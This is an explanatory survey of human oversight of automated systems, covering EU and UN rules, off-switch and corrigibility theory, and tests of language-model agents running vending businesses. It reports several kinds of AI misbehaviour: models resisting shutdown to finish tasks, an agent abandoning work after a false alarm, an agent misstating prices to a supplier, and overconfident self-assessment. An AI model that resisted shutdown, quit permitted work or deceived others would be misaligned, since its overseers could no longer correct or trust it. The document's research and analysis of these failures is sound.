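Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or override the output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have separate EU approval rules, but lawmakers must take it into account when they write those rules.

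The words "in a safe state" require the designer to work out where the system can safely be left before anyone presses the button. Article 14 deals less well with how quickly an overseer can act. In the Cruise collision, an overseer could not have used even a perfect stop button in time. In the power cut, the Waymo cars had already stopped, and the overseers needed a way to get hundreds of them moving.

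UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane while a human sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The car itself must recognise when it is reaching the limits of what it can handle and ask the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" on its own, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Under the original version of the regulation, the car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights flashing until it stops.

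The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres and nine seconds to stop. The car must therefore detect most of its limits more than half a kilometre ahead and keep driving competently after it has asked for help. For a sudden and severe fault, the regulation lets it start the manoeuvre immediately.

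Regulation 157 also specifies what happens if nobody answers. Waymo's confirmation checks had no equivalent that worked at this scale, so the cars kept waiting. A time limit would have helped, but the regulation's default of stopping would not, because it doesn't help a car that is already blocking a junction. After a minute or two without an answer, such a car might do better to cross slowly, as at a four-way stop, or to turn off and park. Which is safer depends on the junction, so the car still needs some ability to judge its surroundings.

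Neither design would have prevented the dragging. Regulation 157 relies on the car to assess its own condition, and the Cruise software got this wrong when it recorded a side impact. Article 14 relies on a person, who in this case would have seen the pictures too late. A stricter default after any impact with a person would not have depended on an accurate diagnosis or a quick human response.

### The UN's rules for cars without a driver

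Regulation 157 does not fit robotaxis because they have no driver to alert. The UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News.

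FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes two texts. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. The other is a Global Technical Regulation for countries, such as the United States and China, that do not take part in the UN's system of mutual vehicle approvals. ERTICO (2026), a European transport technology partnership, expected the regulation to enter into force in late July 2026. That seems early for the UN Regulation, because Regulation 157 took about seven months to come into force after adoption. If the new one took as long, it would come into force in January 2027.

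The new rules rely less on prescribing a particular manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars in service and report on them. This flexibility makes sense when the right response to a fault may be to stop, pull over or keep going, but it makes safety depend heavily on the quality of the argument. A safety case that covers only one car at a time could easily justify letting a car wait at an unlit traffic light for a human to answer, without accounting for how many other cars will be waiting for the same person.

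## The off-switch game: when a system should let others decide

Waymo's designers had decided in advance when a car should stop and ask a person, and during the power cut that rule left cars waiting too long for help. A more general question is what a machine built to serve people gains by letting them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a small mathematical model of a robot, a human and a switch.

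A machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct, because it can't finish most tasks once it is switched off. A program that only maximises success at its task may therefore do better by keeping the switch out of reach. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction, a sense of the term that Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. In their definition, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would leave its off switch alone because doing so served its own goal.

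### What waiting is worth

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. Its goal is to get the human as much value as possible, but it knows only how likely each value of U is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth E[U], the average of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

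A rational human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, and it is never worse on average than the other two options. The proof takes two lines:

1. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) ≥ U and max(U, 0) ≥ 0.
2. Taking averages, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever U could turn out either positive or negative.

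Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, the human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting helps the robot only because the human's choice is linked to U. If the human flipped a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which can also turn a robot off but gives it no information about whether the action was good.

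### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. If the human judges correctly 80% of the time, good actions go ahead in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases and bad ones in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Waiting is then worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.2. If the delay also does 1 unit of harm, by taking up time or blocking a road, waiting is worth 2.2.

Waiting for an answer can easily make asking worse than not asking. If each minute of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1, the robot in this example should switch itself off if it expects to wait more than 3.2 minutes. When many machines need the same few people, as in San Francisco, the wait can exceed a limit like this even if those people judge as well as before.

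The value of waiting also depends on which mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β makes the choice more random. With β = 10, this human allows the good action 73% of the time and stops the bad one 88% of the time. The human is then right 79% of the time overall, and waiting is worth 3.4. If the human were right 79% of the time about each action, waiting would be worth only about 3.1, because the bad action's harm is twice the good action's benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs about U, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

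A robot that is certain of U has less reason to wait. If it is sure that U is +10, it expects 10 from acting and only 8 from asking a human who is right 80% of the time. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation leads a robot that is wrongly certain to bypass a competent adult.

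Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

### Human judgement against the robot's own

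So far the robot has had only the odds to go on. Suppose it can also examine each case and judge correctly whether the action is good with probability q. If it then decides alone, its expected payoff is 6q − 8(1 − q) = 14q − 8. Waiting for the human, who is right 80% of the time, lowers the payoff by 1 and so yields 14(0.8) − 8 − 1 = 2.2. The robot therefore does better alone only if q exceeds about 0.73. If waiting didn't lower the payoff, q would have to exceed 0.8, the human's own accuracy. So when waiting lowers the payoff, it can be better to let the robot decide even if it is less accurate than the human.

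The robot can also combine the two judgements. It might drop any action it judges bad and ask the human only about the rest. If q is 0.75 and the human's mistakes are independent of the robot's, this does better than leaving every decision to either of them:

| How the decision is made | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Robot acts in every case | −2 |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 |
| Human who is always right decides, at no cost | 6 |
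| Human who is right 80% of the time decides, at a cost of 1 | 2.2 |
| Robot that is right 75% of the time decides | 2.5 |
| That robot filters, then the 80% human decides the rest, at a cost of 1 each | 2.65 |

All this assumes that the robot knows q, but its estimate may be wrong. A robot that puts q at 0.8 will decide alone, expecting 3.2. If its real accuracy is 0.6, it will get 0.4 on average, when waiting would have earned 2.2. Underestimating q does harm too, because a robot that is right 90% of the time may wait when it could earn 4.6 by deciding alone. If the estimate comes from the same faulty model as the judgements, this is a shared error, like KataGo's.

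A safer source for q is a record of past judgements and their results, kept by somebody else. The record will have gaps, because when a human stops an action, nobody finds out how it would have turned out. AlphaGo Zero's designers could fill a similar gap by playing some games to the end, but nobody should let a robot carry out a random tenth of the actions that people have judged dangerous.

A robot can also raise q by learning from the people who supervise it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then acts on that estimate. It proves that if the human is not perfectly rational and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot of the second kind achieves a higher value than the obedient one, because many noisy orders together contain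 more information than the latest one. In the running example, the majority of three independent verdicts, each 80% reliable, is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the value from 3.2 to 4.5 before any deductions.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot follows fewer orders as its estimate of the human's preferences improves, until it follows only those that are best for the human anyway. This is an argument against judging a robot by obedience alone, but it depends heavily on the robot's model being correct. The model describes each action by a list of features that the human may care about. When the list was missing features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For instance, a delivery robot with no feature for noise could treat repeated orders to slow down at night as mistakes. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient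 than necessary but did no lasting damage.

They also gave the robot a way to detect this fault. It obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order had it been the first it received. With their method of estimating preferences, a robot with a sound model should nearly always follow a first order, because it has no earlier evidence against it. If the robot would have refused many of the ten, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when the list was complete.

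There is also a limit to what a robot can learn from watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where the same action suits two different goals. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and a perfectly rational person takes the one action that serves A best. If that action is also one of two equally good ways to pursue B, then by Bayes' rule A is only two-thirds likely. A robot that becomes certain of A after this one observation has made a mistake, even though the person is perfectly rational.

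### A robot with the wrong values

A more serious objection is that the proof in the off-switch game takes its averages over the true possibilities for U, while the robot takes them over whatever its programmers wrote. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a single programming error can do. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows.)

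In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's actual value. In 10% of games, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty robot then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. In 5% of games, the robot has this error and the risky action is worth −50. These games subtract 2.5 from the average payoff, making it negative even if the human gives the best possible orders.

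Adding an off switch doesn't help. When the human orders a shutdown after the risky choice but before the harm, the faulty robot compares the 0 it would get for stopping with the 2 or 54 it would get for continuing, and continues. It treats the order as evidence about which of the two values is correct, but both are above 0, so neither would justify obeying. The same happens in the running example if a sign error turns −20 into +20. The robot calculates that acting is worth 14 and that waiting for the human, who is right 80% of the time, is worth 11.2, so it acts, even though the true value of acting is still −2.

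Carey then changes the robot so that it must obey a shutdown order, whatever it calculates. The human can now order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one is shut down before it does damage, so the average is 0.9. The example illustrates the argument for an outside limit, since the shutdown works without a correct reward function.

The off switch works only while the robot has no way around it. If a faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the human cannot stop it, it takes that route. Carey considers two reward-based remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the working ones, so nobody gains anything. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing removes its reason to resist once it reaches the switch. But if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, such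 as spare parts from dismantling it, the robot avoids it.

A defender of the off-switch game can reply that the faulty robot was too certain, and that a designer should include more possibilities, as Milli and colleagues recommend for features. Carey answers that a robot can't reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so its designers will have to take shortcuts, and any shortcut may contain an error. The check on the first ten orders can miss such an error. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a harmful one as the same action, and always carries out the harmful one. The human orders the good action every time and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the check.

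Carey concludes that a switch meant as a last resort should depend on as little of the robot as possible. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, inside a robot that has a small incentive to keep the module working even if the robot's other values are wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

### When each side has different information

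The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant program has some code that should delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

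| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to average over the types of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she stops the code; on version 2.0 it is 2, so she lets it run. Always waiting is therefore worth 1. Garber and colleagues show that the best plan, worth 1.75, is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only on modern code. Under this plan the assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though both are perfectly rational and have the same goal.

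The human doesn't know U, so her decision can no longer yield max(U, 0). She can only compare 0 with the average of U given what she has seen. Under the best plan, she can also infer from the assistant's choice to wait that the code is modern. The result would be better still if the assistant could report the type of code directly. She could then decide correctly in all four cases, which would be worth 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass her.

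Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the robot can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal plan has it always wait for the human. If it can communicate only part of what it has observed, letting it communicate more can make it wait less. Giving the human more information can also make it wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the optimal plan has it run one type of code without asking. The value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets fewer chances to stop it. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

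These results assume that both sides know each other's strategy, that asking has no drawbacks and that there is only one decision. They still explain why a designer may want a machine to object to an order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go at a green light. The robot may have detected a car she can't see. The paper assumes that a user should be able to override a machine's objection. An override is useful if the robot can first explain why it refused, because the owner can then use its information as well as her own to decide.

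### What a learner makes of interruptions

The off-switch game has a single round, but many machines go on learning while people interrupt them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe how the interruptions can distort what a machine learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. By the same process, a robot could learn to avoid its supervisor or disable its off switch.

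Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as something that temporarily takes over the system's choice of action, not as part of its surroundings. Whether the system learns from the interruption depends on how it updates its estimates.

Q-learning, the method in the grid-world experiment described earlier, updates the value of going outside using max Q(s′, b), the value of the *best* action available there, which is fetching a box. Fetching a box is still the best action when a person forces the robot to stop, so the value of going outside does not fall. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time this is the forced stop, which lowers the value of going outside.

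Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example. A learner can repeat a move that gives a reward of 0.9, or follow a route that gives 1 per step but on which a person may intervene and cancel the reward. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, the two options are worth 1.8 and 2. If the person intervenes at least half the time, the second is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the first, while Q-learning still prefers the second. The repaired version of Sarsa replaces the forced action in its update with one drawn from the learner's own policy, the action it might have taken without the intervention.

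The guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Constant interruption could prevent that, so the proof requires the button to fail sometimes, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the button could still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Other settings make the button more reliable but leave less room to explore. *Policy gradient* methods, which are also common, adjust a program's behaviour directly. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they are not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes fixes this.

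In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad. In their work on safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong instead assume that the reward function is right and the interruption is incidental, so their robot learns nothing from it. If the reward function is wrong, the robot will return to the harmful action after every interruption. Shebs had much the same complaint about killing a stuck process. A designer therefore has to know which kind of stop to expect, or give people separate ways to signal "not now" and "never do that".

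### Putting deference above the task

Theorists have recently looked for ways to make a machine accept shutdown even when its own calculations favour carrying on. Schlatter and colleagues, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), report that unfinished tasks already cause some leading language models to resist shutdown.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from five requirements adapted from Soares and colleagues. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent its own shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi argues that no single reward can guarantee all five in every environment where an agent could also tamper with its reward or score a catastrophe as a success.

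His alternative is to give the agent five separate scores and rank them. Deference to the human comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can compensate for a failure on a higher-ranked score. In the running example, the task is worth between −20 and 20, so acting can gain at most 40 over waiting. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, a difference of 2, so any weight above 20 on deference gives waiting the higher total, leaving aside the three scores in between.

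This removes the robot's accuracy q from the earlier comparison, so the robot waits even if it is always right and the human is not. Nayebi accepts that obedience alone does not guarantee good results. His proof that people benefit on average assumes that the human stops the robot whenever its action looks harmful, and that shutdown does no harm on average. The second assumption fails for a car on a railway crossing.

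The proof also covers imperfectly learned scores. The chance of a violation stays below a constant times the size of the errors, so it is low if the errors are small enough in every situation. Carey's sign error would be large. If it affected the deference score, the agent would prefer acting to waiting, and the bound would be too loose to limit the chance of a violation. Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of getting accurate scores. This is the same problem Carey raised, though it is probably easier to solve for deference than for all human values.

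No procedure can tell, for every finished agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi imagines an agent that misbehaves only if some other program stops. A procedure that could check every such agent could also tell whether any given program will stop, which is the halting problem and cannot be solved in general. He argues that checking a limited number of steps is practical, although test runs could easily miss a failure that happens once in a billion runs.

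*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had similarly required that an agent try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of the shutdown button. The 2026 paper drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It also limits the duty to accept shutdown to specified circumstances, since different situations may call for different behaviour.

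The change would allow a robot that detects its own failure to ask for help in stopping, which Nayebi's third requirement discourages. But that requirement had a purpose. All of Carey's robots that had a large reward for shutting down did so, whether or not anything was wrong with them. An agent that is allowed to ask people to stop it therefore needs a reason to ask only when it is failing, and a fairly accurate way to tell when it is.

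## Language-model agents on long tasks

An agent that is allowed to ask people to stop it needs to be able to tell when it is failing. Researchers can now test whether agents built from language models can do this. These agents write software, place orders and answer customers for hours or days with little supervision.

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with a list of tools, such as sending an e-mail, searching the web or running a piece of code. The model writes out which tool to use, and an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to a record of the task so far. The program feeds this record back to the model, which chooses the next step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long job the program eventually drops or shortens the oldest part of the record.

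The loop has no built-in end. The model may declare the job finished, but developers usually also set a timeout, which can limit the number of steps, the running time or the money spent. The agent's record contains far more information about its progress than a timeout uses, so in principle the agent could notice that it is getting nowhere long before a timeout stops it.

### A simulated vending machine

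In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested how long agents can keep doing a job made up of easy tasks. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. Their agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by e-mail and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, then stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

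The model sees the last 30,000 tokens of the record (a token is a word or part of one) and can save notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the final net worth, which counts cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person did the job once for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
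|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than twice the person's net worth on average, but it made no money in two of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. On average, every model stopped making sales long before its run ended.

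### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began with the same small mistake. A supplier's confirmation e-mail gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods weren't there. The agent only had to wait, or check the storeroom again that evening.

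In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead searched for a support team that did not exist. It had also misread the rule that the business would fail after ten days without paying the fee, taking it to mean ten days without sales. It announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. At message 391 it refused to do anything more, with about $476 of its $500 left. The surrounding program kept replying with a reminder to continue until the run ended at message 1,076, so nearly two-thirds of the run came after the refusal.

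Other models failed differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent new demands every day, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini started describing the tools it was going to use instead of writing the commands to run them, and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after more than 800 messages without useful work. The agent compared the date of a delivery e-mail with the date of its failed attempt to restock, worked out that the goods had arrived after that attempt, and went back to selling.

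In the terms of Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop, these agents noted a real anomaly but assessed it wrongly, as the Cruise car did. They also failed to check whether their repairs had worked, although they received a report every morning of what customers had bought.

In the Sonnet run, the agent also raised a false alarm. It declared a failure that had not happened and gave up, which turned a delay of a few hours into a real loss. Training agents to give up sooner would have made this run worse.

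Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that limited memory caused the collapses. If it had, sales should have stopped at about the time the record reached its limit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before the limit was reached. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. Versions of GPT-4o mini with a longer memory did worse than versions with a shorter one, although with five runs of each that could be chance.

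### What newer models do better

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best average, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Grok 4.3, an older model, averaged only $35.

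The pattern of activity is a better sign of progress than the dollar figures, which can't be compared with those from 2025 because the rules changed. In 2025 the models used their tools less and less as the simulated months passed, but according to Andon Labs, the best ones now keep up a steady rate all year. Some of this improvement may be due to changes in the test, which now has clearer scoring rules and better tools for notes and reminders.

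An agent can work steadily and still get mediocre results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 machines to run from one warehouse for 180 simulated days. Every restocking visit cost money, and unsold goods expired. The five agents included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. Shi and colleagues found that the agents had trouble using feedback to improve their policies. This kind of failure is harder to detect than a collapse, because an agent that follows a poor plan for six months still makes sales every day.

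An agent with a healthy bank balance can have other problems too. In one of the September runs, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower amounts. A monitor that tracked only money would have recorded the discount as progress.

### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to let an agent called Claudius run a small shop with real goods and customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800, according to the blog post *AI Runs the Store*.

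Claudius lost some of the money by selling tungsten cubes, a novelty that employees had asked for, for less than it had paid. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) blames the developers more than the agent for this, because Claudius at first had no stock system to look up what an item had cost. Without that figure, Claudius could not tell whether it was selling at a loss.

Discounts are a clearer case of failed self-correction. When employees asked why Claudius gave them discounts even though they were nearly all of its customers, it acknowledged the mistake and announced an end to discount codes. A few days later it was offering them again.

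In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed the shop's procedures. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that checklists helped a great deal. Claudius now had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. Such a checklist doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged grand messages about eternity through the night. HackerNoon sensibly concludes that another AI is a poor remedy if it has the same flaws as the first. Claudius and Cash shared an error, as the Go programs did.

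Late in 2025 the Wall Street Journal let Claudius and its chief executive run a snack kiosk in its newsroom. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a first-hand account, says that Claudius at first needed a person's approval for each order but was later free to make single purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000. Nearly 70 journalists then bargained with it. One sent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it responded by declaring a giveaway. The kiosk lost over $1,000. Like a cap on single orders at Knight Capital, the $80 limit did not restrict the total, nor did it stop Claudius from giving goods away.

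These failures have not deterred Andon Labs. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent has $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. The founders say they monitor every interaction, so for now the safety of the arrangement depends on people outside it.

### Whether agents can predict failure

Researchers can measure self-monitoring more exactly on programming tasks, because automatic tests show whether the agent's code works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short tasks before attempting them. Every model's average estimate was higher than its real success rate. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally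 no better at this, except within the Claude family.

Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. Most models' estimates did not improve as they got to know the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but by the late steps the two groups were harder to tell apart by confidence than at the start. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

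In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each repair, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. During the work, the second agent saw the first agent's record so far. At the end, it saw only the task and the changed code.

| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Three-quarters through | After the finished repair | Actual success rate |
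|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates fell in the middle about as much on repairs that worked as on repairs that didn't, so the drop was little use as a warning. For Claude Opus 4.5, they fell slightly more on the repairs that worked, by 46 points compared with 38. If a supervisor had used this doubt to stop 60% of Claude's runs early, and the doubt was equally common in good and bad runs, the supervisor would have stopped 16 of the 27 runs that would have succeeded and 44 of the 73 that would have failed. The remaining 40 runs would succeed 27% of the time, the same rate as before. The supervisor would have saved some money, but stopping runs at random would have saved as much.

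Barkan's Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while Kaddour's Claude agents grew less confident. The experiments used different tasks and models, and the working model judged itself in Barkan's, whereas a second copy judged the record in Kaddour's. The instructions may also have contributed, because Kaddour and colleagues asked the second agent to look for signs of confusion, and a long record of trial and error contains many. Estimates made late in the work did not reliably separate success from failure in either experiment.

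A reviewing agent seems to become more confident of success when it can see finished code. On one repair to a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success when it had seen only the task, and it correctly named the main risk. When it could see a plausible-looking repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed. Across all the tasks, the estimates can be scored by how often a repair that worked was given a higher chance of success than one that failed. Guessing would score 50%. Claude scored 64% before the work began and 55% when it could see the finished code, and the other two models' scores also fell. Each model's drop could be due to chance, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

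Kaddour and colleagues got better results by asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs before estimating the chance that a repair would work. The share of failed repairs given estimates of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

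For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so the reviewer became less overconfident but no better at finding the failures. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but again not by enough to rule out chance. Using a reviewer from another company didn't eliminate the overconfidence either. Both experiments predate the models that now lead Vending-Bench 2. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports only limited work on how well models know their own capabilities.

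### Declining a task, giving up and asking for help

Overconfidence does the most harm when an agent has to decide whether to attempt a task. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model could decline a contract at no cost. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success or lost $1 for failure, and it learned the result before the next offer. Each model could solve about half of the tasks it was offered, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

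Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses and was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, mostly because it accepted fewer contracts, but it became no better at picking the right ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. After nine contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the estimates needed correcting.

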